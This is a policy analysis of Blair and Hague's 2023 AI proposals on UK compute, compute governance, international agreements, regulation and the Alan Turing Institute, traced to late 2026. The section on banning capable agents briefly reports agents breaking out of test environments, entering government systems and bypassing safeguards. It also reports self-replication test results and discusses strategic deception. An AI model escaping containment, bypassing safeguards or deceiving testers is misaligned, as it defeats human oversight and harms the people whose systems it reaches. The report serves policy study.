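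Ownership also carries a political risk, as the Edinburgh project showed. It depends on one large spending decision, which a new government can reverse before the machine is built. Ministers can cut a cloud budget too, but researchers would already have had some computing time by then. Once a supercomputer is running, owning it is politically safer than renting, because switching it off saves little money and looks foolish.

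### Would anyone use it?

The panel had good evidence that Britain's existing computers were full, but this didn't show that researchers could use ten times the planned number of chips, because free computing time always attracts applicants. Early figures from Bristol and Cambridge suggest that most users want modest amounts. Even if all 414 university projects had run at once on the two finished machines, each would have had about 16 chips.

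London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, though it saw signs that the machines were becoming a constraint. Demand has grown since then, partly because the government's Sovereign AI fund gives computing time to the companies it supports. A pool of 30,000 in 2024 would probably have stood partly idle for a year or two. Building up gradually avoided that waste, but nobody found out what British researchers might have attempted with much more computing power.

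Forecasts of future demand are less reliable than they look. Technopolis, another consultancy, estimated for the government that Britain needs 33 billion to 40 billion hours of H100 chip time a year, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the current estimate means about four million chips in constant use. At 700 watts each, they would draw around three gigawatts, but the roadmap implies that all of Britain's data centres had a total capacity of about two gigawatts in 2025. Either the estimate includes a lot of work that British users send abroad, or it is too high.

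Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced computing. On the same scale, that share would be at least five billion chip-hours a year, but Isambard-AI and Dawn can supply fewer than 60 million, so the two estimates cannot be measuring the same thing. The 15 per cent figure came from a survey that, as Technopolis acknowledged, probably over-represented users of the national machines.

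A companion study predicts £6 of economic benefit for every £1 of public money spent on AI computing. That ratio depends heavily on what researchers would have done without the new British machines. Some would have rented chips or used a European supercomputer, so the estimate should include only the extra work that the British machines make possible.

Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, found that much of the existing capacity in Britain's private data centres sat unused and that American technology giants were taking over the sector. If that is right, Britain may need fewer new buildings than the industry claims. But researchers cannot use empty, powered space until someone installs accelerators in it, and most older data centres cannot cool them.

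### American chips

Both of Britain's AI supercomputers run on American processors, Nvidia's in Bristol and Intel's in Cambridge. A larger pool of the same kind would have meant buying more from suppliers Britain already relied on. Blair and Hague wrote that importing ever more high-performance chips might be unwise and that some of the money might be better spent on domestic capacity. They asked for a new semiconductor strategy within six months.

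Owning the hardware still gives some protection. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost them at once, because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A chip in Bristol keeps working whatever the US government decides, and the risk comes later, when its owner needs spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips. The roadmap therefore defines sovereignty as having capacity on British soil that the government can direct, rather than making everything at home. It also commits the government to buying from a range of suppliers. That protects Britain against one company's prices or delays, but not against American export controls if all the suppliers are American.

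The government's longer-term answer is to buy British designs. On 7 December 2026 it awarded the first contracts under its June promise to buy novel chips. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the contracts went to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose systems will become part of the AI Research Resource. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026), the contracts should create 450 jobs.

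This is close to what Blair and Hague wanted when they recommended using supercomputer purchases to stimulate British industry. It also carries a risk for the researchers, because a new chip with fast specifications can still be slow to adopt if nobody's programs run on it. Nvidia's strength lies partly in software that AI developers have used for well over a decade. The three contracts take up more than a third of the £400 million set aside for chips in the new national supercomputer. The remaining £250 million or so will probably go to established suppliers, most of which are American.

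## Rules for large training runs, bans and a regulator

Blair and Hague wanted the government to attach conditions to the extra computing power. They complained that the compute review had neglected compute governance, which means using access to computing power to steer how people develop AI. A government can do this by promoting access for groups that lack it, restricting access to approved users, or monitoring who uses the machines. The 30,000 accelerators were meant to promote access. To restrict and monitor it, Blair and Hague proposed that the heaviest users of the AI Research Resource accept outside scrutiny, that companies renting out very large amounts of compute verify their customers' identities, and that laboratories report any training run on the scale of GPT-4 or above.

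They took these ideas, with credit, from *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, a four-page paper by Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues. The paper called the review a missed opportunity because the review gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no recommendations. The five authors worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge; the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford; and OpenAI.

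Tiered access had been proposed even earlier. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, recommended it in evidence to the review's panel on 5 August 2022, ten months before the June report. They had already suggested it to American officials who were planning a similar resource.

The case for monitoring compute is that models trained with more of it tend to perform better, and a model that performs better can do more good or more harm. Data matters too, but there is no agreed way to measure its quality. Whittlestone and colleagues added that computing hardware is centralised, easy to count and hard to duplicate. Google's PaLM, a leading model of 2022, took more than 64 days to train on thousands of chips. Heim and Anderljung estimated the cost at $9 million to $23 million in rented computing. Few organisations can train models on this scale, so a government could monitor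 them and leave everyone else alone.

In the same evidence, Heim and Anderljung described a dangerous use of AI that a rule aimed at models like GPT-4 would not have covered. Scientists took an AI system for discovering drugs and set it to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours, on their company's own server, it found several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

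### How the three conditions would have worked

Under tiered access, a student who wanted a few chips for a week would fill in an ordinary application. A team that wanted hundreds of chips for months would also have to explain how someone might misuse its model and how it would prevent that. Outside reviewers would assess the largest projects. This would cost little, and the government could probably have started without a new law, since officials have to choose between applicants anyway. But it would cover only people who relied on the state for their chips, which the leading companies did not. Blair and Hague asked the Competition and Markets Authority to help explore the idea, an odd choice because it polices mergers and monopolies.

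A review before training also doesn't cover what happens to the model afterwards. To address this, Heim and Anderljung proposed that the state host the finished models behind an API and monitor how people used them.

The checks on customers would work like banks' "know your customer" checks, which make it harder to launder money. A cloud company would verify who was renting a very large number of chips, compare the name with blacklists, and consider whether the work might contribute to human-rights abuses. Whittlestone and colleagues expected this to affect only a handful of customers. The company might not be able to see what a customer was training, but it could work out the maximum size of the run from the number of chips rented and the length of the rental. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, can do about 10<sup>25</sup>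 operations, or half of what GPT-4 probably needed.

A determined customer could get round this rule. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a customer could start a run with one supplier and finish it with another, and neither would see an unusually large run. The government could spot this only if it collected both suppliers' records. The customer could also rent chips in a country without such a rule. And a company that owns its data centres, as Google does, has no supplier to check it.

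Reporting would cover Google as well, because the duty would fall on the developer. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested starting with a voluntary pilot and possibly moving on to licences. Blair and Hague wrote that laboratories should be "required or encouraged" to report, but they left out licences and did not specify whether the report would come before or after the run. The timing matters because a report beforehand would let officials ask about security and testing before the model exists.

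Although OpenAI, a market leader, was involved, the reporting rule seems unlikely to have been meant to burden its competitors, since in mid-2023 OpenAI was the only developer known to have trained a model large enough to be covered. The same concern would have been more reasonable about licences.

The bigger problem with reporting is that developers keep learning to do more with less. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute used to train a language model:

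training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, yet it beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests, and its developer would not have had to report it.

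Building on someone else's model is cheaper still. Blair and Hague mentioned that researchers at Stanford had built a model comparable to GPT-3 for $600 by starting from Meta's LLaMA. A rule applied to each training run separately would miss such work, however often people repeated it. Adding up all the compute behind a model would help only if the original model was large enough to count.

Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at roughly GPT-4's scale by June 2025. A government would therefore have to keep revising the threshold, and would need people who knew enough to do so.

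Blair and Hague added a proposal that cloud companies report when they helped to run models on a large scale, as well as when they helped to train them. This has become more relevant since late 2024, because developers have improved their models' answers by letting them compute for longer before replying, and a rule about training does not measure that computation.

### The American and European thresholds

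Two much larger jurisdictions adopted thresholds within 14 months of the June report. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the American government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, how they were protecting it and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, which partly addressed the problem of small but dangerous systems. The order also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. The department had not finished the rules when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

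The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

| | Threshold in operations | Compared with GPT-4 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
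| Blair and Hague, June 2023 | GPT-4's training run, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Same | Not adopted in Britain |
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | About five times as much | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10<sup>25</sup> | About half | In force |

The European rule is the best designed of the three because its threshold is only a starting point. A developer can argue that its large model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that looks dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the EU's threshold too, but the Commission could still have designated it.

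Blair and Hague had written that no country had a comprehensive approach to compute governance and that Britain could lead. They were right about the opportunity, and the draft AI Act they criticised did not yet contain a compute threshold. There is little sign that either government got the idea from them. Researchers had been promoting it for at least a year, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said publicly that governments should know about very large training runs.

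### A regulator between Brussels and Washington

Blair and Hague disliked both of the main Western approaches to regulation. They cited open-source developers who feared that the EU's "one-size-fits-all" rules would entrench large companies. They thought the United States had invested too little in its own expertise to set standards confidently. In 2022 the US government spent $1.73 billion on AI research outside defence, much of it through contractors, compared with $42 billion in today's money on NASA in one year of the space race.

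The Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain to have lighter rules than the EU, enforced by a regulator that understood the technology. Britain would diverge from EU law but let companies choose to have their models assessed against EU standards, so that they could export. It would broadly follow American standards at first, while Sentinel, the proposed national laboratory, built a coalition of countries. In the medium term Britain would create an AI regulator in tandem with Sentinel, and it might then move away from the American approach.

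The first stage would have changed little, because the main American standard for AI risk in June 2023 was a voluntary framework, and Britain could align with it without passing a law. This was hard to reconcile with the institute's statement that Britain could not delay regulation. The institute may have thought that a regulator set up before Sentinel would not know what to ask for. That is a fair argument for the order it chose, but the country would have had no binding rules until Sentinel was built.

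Sunak's government also chose not to legislate. Its March 2023 white paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety, transparency and fairness, and ruled out a new AI regulator for the time being. In October Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Blair and Hague agreed that AI was not yet fully understood, but concluded that the state should build a laboratory and a regulator together, while Sunak built only the testing body.

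Following American standards would have tied British rules to changes in American politics. If Britain had copied Biden's reporting rule in 2023, it would have had to decide whether to keep it when Biden left office in January 2025. Keir Starmer's government stayed close to Washington. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries had endorsed.

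Some evidence supports the case for light regulation. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had delays even though it had no AI law during those years, so other causes must also matter, perhaps data-protection rules or the size of the market.

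The voluntary EU assessments were less important than they sounded, because any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to comply with the AI Act whether or not Britain helps. The developers of most leading models therefore already assess and document them for the EU, and British users may benefit from that work even though Britain has no say in the rules.

### Bletchley Park and the question of China

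Blair and Hague wanted Britain to bring all countries together, "regardless of the status of diplomatic relations", in a loose agreement on basic principles for AI, with no legal force. They included China because they assumed no government wanted AI it could not control, though they noted that the Chinese Communist Party's reasons for wanting control were sometimes very different from Britain's. Their model was the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which leading scientists warned about nuclear war.

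Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not, and promised to study the risks together. The declaration set no limits on models and created no enforcement body.

Sunak had announced the summit before the June report, but Blair and Hague may have influenced his decision to invite China. The government confirmed the invitation only in September, and some Conservatives, including Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, objected strongly. Public support from Hague, a former Conservative foreign secretary, would have helped Sunak answer them. But Sunak had other good reasons to invite China, since a declaration about global risks would have looked weak without the second-largest AI power. China did not attend the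 smaller meeting on the second day, where governments and companies discussed testing.

Several companies published their safety policies before the summit at the government's request. In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is the closest Sunak's diplomacy came to a ban, but each company sets its own level and decides whether a model has reached it.

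### The United Nations and nuclear weapons

Besides principles, Blair and Hague wanted Britain to use its permanent seat on the UN Security Council to push for a framework or treaty on the most urgent dangers. Negotiations would cover autonomous weapons, the use of AI in BSL-4 laboratories (which handle the deadliest pathogens), and whether to ban some kinds of AI altogether. Blair and Hague did not want to use the Global Digital Compact, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was already preparing and which also dealt with less pressing subjects such as internet access. But they liked several of his ideas, including a fund for research on existential risks.

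UN member states adopted the compact anyway in September 2024. As a result, the General Assembly set up two new bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise research on AI without telling governments what to do. The other is an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither can ban or inspect anything, and their remit excludes military uses of AI, so they cannot take up autonomous or nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately in Geneva since 2014. Britain has not led the push for a treaty there, and has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough.

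Blair and Hague's criticism of the compact looks sound, because a broad negotiation did produce weak institutions, but a narrower one might have produced nothing. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, and Blair and Hague did not explain what would persuade all three to accept limits on a technology they were competing over.

Nuclear weapons were a sensible place to begin, since governments have little to gain from letting software decide to start a nuclear war. The United States had recently called on countries to keep humans in control of decisions about using these weapons, and Britain had made a similar commitment. Blair and Hague wanted the two countries to negotiate the same promise from every nuclear power. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.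 Britain was not a party to their statement, which included no way of checking compliance and did not bind Russia or the other nuclear states.

### The suggested ban on capable agents

The boldest passage in the June report concerned AI that acts on its own. Blair and Hague distinguished "augmentative" AI, which helps a person do something, from "agent-like executive AI", which does it for them. They thought that highly capable agents might prove too dangerous for anyone to develop. They also listed other abilities that governments should consider banning:

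- impersonating a specific person without permission
- strategic deception
- copying itself from machine to machine without human help, as a computer virus does
- creating biological weapons or deploying nuclear ones.

AI agents were crude in June 2023. Hobbyists had connected GPT-4 to programs that let it set its own tasks, but it usually repeated steps without making progress. Three years later, companies sell agents that write software, search the web and operate other programs, and the most capable can work for hours without supervision. A general ban on agents would now take away tools that many businesses use every day.

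It would also be hard to write, because the same model can answer a question or act as an agent, depending on the software around it. A simple program can make it act as an agent by sending it a goal, carrying out the action it proposes, returning the result and requesting the next step. Regulators could not identify the dangerous use by examining the model alone, so they would have to regulate what people connect it to, how long it runs, and whether anyone has to approve its actions.

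The worry behind the proposal now looks better founded than the remedy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties, lists recent cases in which agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which agents behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions. Ministers are setting up a specialist team for such incidents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

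Policy has moved from forbidding agents to containing them. The committee's list of gaps in British rules includes the lack of controls on how companies train and use models internally before release, and the lack of containment that the state can enforce. Both measures would apply at the stage where several of the 2026 incidents began, without restricting ordinary commercial agents.

The other suggested bans include using AI to make biological weapons and to impersonate people. International law already forbids biological weapons, whoever designs them, so the first ban would add something only if it also applied to the companies that build the AI tools. Impersonation is easier to define, and Britain has made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, though not to imitate people in general.

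A ban on self-replication would be fairly clear, and few legitimate users need an AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers. Testing for the ability is difficult because it combines ordinary skills such as renting a server and moving files. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that two leading models succeeded at more than 60 per cent of its self-replication tasks in controlled conditions, which does not mean they could replicate outside the tests or would try to. Existing hacking law may not help much, because the basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and a developer whose agent escapes by accident may not have known.

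Strategic deception is the hardest to ban. A model that can write a convincing villain or play poker has the ability to deceive. A workable rule would have to forbid a model from misleading its users or testers, and no laboratory can reliably prove that a model never will.

### British law in late 2026

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It had not passed any by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Britain also has no AI regulator. The AI Security Institute relies on the companies' consent, and the committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of accidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk.

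Ministers have instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the cybersecurity rules for essential services and the technology companies that supply them. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that organisations covered by the bill would have to give a first notice within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. They would have to report some breaches even if the service kept running.

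The government began to add AI to the bill in the autumn, after the summer's incidents. In early September, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A British minister could use such powers to close a data centre in Britain or cut off access to a foreign service, but not to stop a model running in Virginia or an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

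The government had trouble agreeing on how far to go. On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were presenting Britain as a global leader on AI rules while still undecided about which risks those rules should address. Four days later, the Cabinet Office promised to examine whether the bill could cover loss of control and how organisations might report near misses as well as accidents.

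Near-miss reporting resembles a minor recommendation that Blair and Hague made in June 2023 for a database where people could report problems with AI in public services, including safety and fairness. The version under discussion is more serious in one way, because it could draw on reports from hospitals, utilities and their suppliers. But it mostly covers security and would not record an unfair decision about someone's benefits.

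The government introduced the amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way for the government to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Elle Smith read it much more broadly. She argued that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it if it refused. She also objected that the government had introduced the amendment so late that Parliament would have about one day to examine it.

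Both readings may be right, because a power can have a narrow purpose and wide wording. Smith's stronger point is about timing. Powers over foreign AI developers would be the largest change in British AI regulation since 2023, and they deserved more than an amendment at the last substantive stage of a bill about something else. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A law that covered only British companies would miss nearly all of them. Imposing requirements on any company that supplies British hospitals and power stations is one of the few ways Britain can reach these developers, much as Blair and Hague had wanted to use government purchasing.

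The clause focuses on the services that AI might damage, whereas the June 2023 proposals focused on the training run. On the government's account of the clause, a developer could train a model far larger than GPT-4 in Britain and have no duty to report it unless the model was involved in an incident or supplied an essential service. This approach may be more useful for AI agents, since the damage they can do depends on what they have access to. But it gives officials less warning, and early warning was the main attraction of reporting training runs.

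The committee recommended going much further than the bill, with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment, and protection for whistleblowers. It is also collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention that Britain might seek during its G20 presidency in 2027.

The cyber bill was still not law at the end of November. MPs debated the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. After the bill passes, ministers will still have to consult industry and write secondary legislation before the AI provisions take full effect.

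## Replacing the Alan Turing Institute's AI work and the AI Council

Blair and Hague wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council and wind down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work. They doubted that ministers could regulate AI well, or build a laboratory to study it, with the advisers available in 2023. Much of the official advice came from the council, whose members met every few months, and the institute, a charity that serves as the national institute for data science and AI.

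Blair and Hague complained that official advisers had missed the transformer and its use in large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They put this down partly to a generational change. Neural networks had been out of favour in Britain until about 2013, so many senior professors had made their names in other kinds of AI. Blair and Hague compared these professors to the biochemists of the 1940s, whose approach to studying life gave way to molecular biology in the 1950s.

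The Tony Blair Institute wanted ministers to listen to younger researchers and to "leading global tech companies". A joint team from Number 10 and the science department would advise the prime minister, mainly on AI at first. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small unit in the department, would run scenario exercises across Whitehall and poll a panel of outside experts, much like an American panel that publishes economists' answers to policy questions. The Turing's AI funding would go to Sentinel, the proposed national laboratory, and the Turing could then concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of real things, such as bridges or engines, that engineers update with measurements.

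### Did the advisers miss language models?

The AI Council's minutes mostly support the complaint. Those for September 2021, April 2022 and September 2022 cover regulation, health, copyright and the national AI strategy, but do not mention language models. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and it released ChatGPT two months after the last of these meetings. The minutes are short, and members may have discussed language models elsewhere, but the subject was clearly not a priority.

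The complaint about the transformer is less fair to the council. Google researchers published the design in 2017, two years before the government set the council up. The council also reacted quickly to ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. It drafted its memo on language models in December, citing GPT-3 and reporting that the Turing was already consulting companies and public bodies through a "Foundation Model programme". The Turing had probably begun that work before ChatGPT became famous.

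Blair and Hague also cited as evidence that the latest AI strategies of the Turing, Cambridge University and the government contained little or nothing about language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing 2.0* (2023) gives language models one sentence in its introduction, on their ability to write poetry and code, and later suggests that ChatGPT could help people at work instead of replacing them. Its main subjects were health, defence and the environment. The strategy came out four months after ChatGPT, and the national institute for AI should have had more to say about language models by then.

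The UK government's *National AI Strategy* is a weaker example because it dates from 2021. It promised to set up "horizon scanning functions" to make the government more aware of AI safety, and said the government took seriously the long-term risk of AGI with the wrong goals. Ministers had therefore been warned, but almost two years later the science department still had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI. Better advisers would not have solved that problem unless ministers had also acted on their advice.

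It is also unclear whether technology companies would have given better warning. The council already included Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer of DeepMind, and Chris Bishop of Microsoft's research laboratory. Bishop missed all three of the meetings above. Ibrahim attended them, but her presence was evidently not enough to get language models onto the agenda. She ran the business side of DeepMind, so a research scientist might have been more useful, though companies have good reasons not to discuss their research plans in front of competitors. Blair and Hague knew that companies' advice could be self-interested, and they wanted public laboratories partly so that the government would have its own experts.

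### The end of the AI Council

The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, eight days after the June report came out. Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, told members that their terms were ending. An official said the department would instead consult individual experts as issues came up, and would invite the council's members to be among them. The members asked for a new system that would challenge ministers and anticipate developments, which was roughly what Blair and Hague thought the council had failed to do.

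The government announced the decision on 7 July. DSIT's *AI Council* (2023) noted that members served fixed terms of up to three years, and that the government had promised in its March white paper on AI regulation to review the council's role. The fixed terms explain the decision only in part. The council had existed for four years, so ministers must already have extended or renewed some members' terms, and in 2021 they had promised to "renew and strengthen" the council. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a minister gave a more positive reason in October, saying that a wider group would bring more diverse advice.

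The government closed the AI Council, as Blair and Hague had asked, but probably not because of their report. Eight days is very little time for a department to decide to close a committee, design a replacement and brief a minister. However, at the council's meeting on 26 April, members were still looking forward to working with the new taskforce, and the minutes do not mention closure. Ministers may therefore have decided in May or early June, when Blair and Hague's team was finishing the report and talking to some of the same people. The report thanked Marc Warner, who sat on the council.

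In September 2023 ministers also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on the responsible use of data and AI. Computer Weekly reported that Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair and a former AI Council member, had suspected this was coming but that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

The replacement met only part of Blair and Hague's request. Officials could now call whichever expert they needed, which is quicker than waiting for a quarterly meeting. But the council had published its minutes, and Blair and Hague's panel would have published its members' opinions. Outsiders can't easily find out what a minister heard in a private conversation, or check three years later whether it was right. The taskforce came closest to the joint team because it reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.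 Burnham went further in July 2026 by moving AI strategy to the centre of government.

### The case for closing the Turing's AI work

Blair and Hague wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They relied on an earlier attack published by the data science section of the Royal Statistical Society. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) reports that Martin Goodson, then of the society, had called the Turing "at best irrelevant" to modern AI in Britain. The investor Nathan Benaich called Blair and Hague's assessment "much-needed" in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*. He was not fully independent, since the report thanked him and he spoke at its launch event.

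Blair and Hague pointed to Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, and to EleutherAI to show that money was not the whole problem. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online, and by 2022 they had used donated computing power to train and release a language model with 20 billion parameters. If volunteers could do that, the Turing could have done something similar.

The government and five universities founded the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 to work on "big data", and AI was added to its remit later. It brought academics from different universities together on practical problems, wrote guidance on AI ethics for the public sector, and analysed data during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mila, by contrast, had specialised in neural networks for decades, and EleutherAI existed to build language models. Comparing the Turing with them shows that Britain lacked an organisation like these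 and that a modest budget might have paid for one, but not that the Turing did its own job badly.

The weakness extended beyond the Turing. Times Higher Education cited an analysis of the leading AI papers of 2020, which found that DeepMind had produced the vast majority of those from Britain. Universities in China, Canada, the United States and Switzerland had many more highly cited papers than British universities did. Closing one institute would not have changed that. Blair and Hague's proposals to train more doctoral students, pay them better and give them enough computing power addressed the problem more directly.

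The Tony Blair Institute argued for closing the Alan Turing Institute rather than reforming it because modern AI would require too many changes of personnel. This argument is weaker for the Turing than it would be for a laboratory full of permanent staff with the wrong skills, because the Turing drew many of its researchers from partner universities and could have invited different ones. EPSRC, the research council that was the Turing's main public funder, could also have told it to build language models and cut its grant if it failed, which would have been a cheaper first step.

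Closing the Turing would not have freed much money either. In 2024 its public funding was set at £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year. Blair and Hague used DeepMind's costs, which they put at £1 billion a year, as their benchmark for Sentinel, and the Turing's annual public funding would have covered about one week of that. The Turing also had money from companies, charities and universities, which ministers could not have just handed to another laboratory.

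Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, responded to the report by defending the institute's practical work and asking for "significant investment" in AI research. In its March strategy, the Turing had cited a 2022 paper by the Tony Blair Institute as evidence that some problems are too large for one university and too long-term for a loose network. Three months later, the Tony Blair Institute still supported national laboratories but wanted one other than the Turing.

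### New money, then a crisis

Sunak's government did not wind down the Turing's AI work. An independent panel reviewed the Turing in September 2023 as part of a five-yearly assessment. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) names the panel's chair as Nick Jennings, who had been on the AI Council until the summer of 2023. Blair and Hague might have taken this as proof that the same few professors were judging one another, although Jennings had also helped to write the council's April briefing on foundation models.

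According to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024), the panel found clear value in the Turing's work and wanted a stronger funding settlement, but thought its management structure was holding it back. More than a dozen universities backed the institute, so any sharp change of direction was likely to disappoint some of them. UKRI, which includes EPSRC, agreed the £100 million package the same year, and the institute was to be reformed rather than closed, at least for the time being.

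Labour was less patient, and in July 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Turing in a letter that defence and national security should be a "core" of its activities. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025) reported that the Centre for British Progress wanted to replace the entire board and appoint a chief executive with defence experience. The Turing agreed to do more for defence, but its leaders said they would keep their most valuable health and environmental research, partly because private and philanthropic funders wanted it (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*).

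The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September. Kyle lost his job in a reshuffle the same month, but the government kept his policy. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament that the Turing still had to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Some employees wanted a complete change of leadership. Others argued that the turn to defence would damage British ambitions in AI, as Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported.

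Staff at the Alan Turing Institute sent its board a letter of no confidence in 2024, and whistleblowers later accused the trustees of neglecting strategy and accountability. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, responded by giving the trustees formal guidance on their duties, according to AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review*.

In October 2025 the Turing launched a programme that included AI tools to protect energy, transport and other utilities from cyberattacks. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reported that a former RAF air commodore, Blythe Crawford, would advise the board on defence. UKRI carried out another review and published the results in April 2026. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the Turing's science but concluded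 that its value for money was "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence, and told the Turing to bring back outside scientific advice. The chair, Doug Gurr, left that month to lead the Competition and Markets Authority, according to AI CERTs.

George Williamson, who had run the government unit that makes gadgets for the intelligence agencies, became the Alan Turing Institute's chief executive in May. In October, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported that Williamson thought Britain needed some AI it could use without anyone's permission. He accepted that the Turing could not match the leading companies' budgets but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. On 23 October the Turing advertised a senior research post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language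 Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year. The Turing now plans to build the language models that Blair and Hague accused it of overlooking, though the salary is far below what a leading AI company would pay.

By 30 November the outlook had improved. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that academic reviewers had found "positive progress".

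### How much of this followed from the report

Blair and Hague thought the Turing was too weak in modern AI and should leave the subject to a new laboratory. After 2024 it came under pressure to make a different change. Kyle wanted it to keep working on AI, but for the armed forces and security services. His policy fitted a wider Labour effort to tie research money to the government's priorities, and the industrial strategy of June 2025 had just named defence as a sector for growth. The staff revolt and the complaints about the trustees had separate causes.

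The report may still have mattered in two ways. It gave the Turing's critics a prominent text to cite, and *How not to build an AI Institute* quoted it two years later. It also argued for the kind of body that took over part of the Turing's role. Smith had wanted the Turing to be the government's trusted adviser on AI risks, but within five months of the report the AI Safety Institute was doing much of that job with new funding, and the Turing needed another purpose. But Sunak had his own reasons for creating the AI Safety Institute, so even this influence is uncertain.

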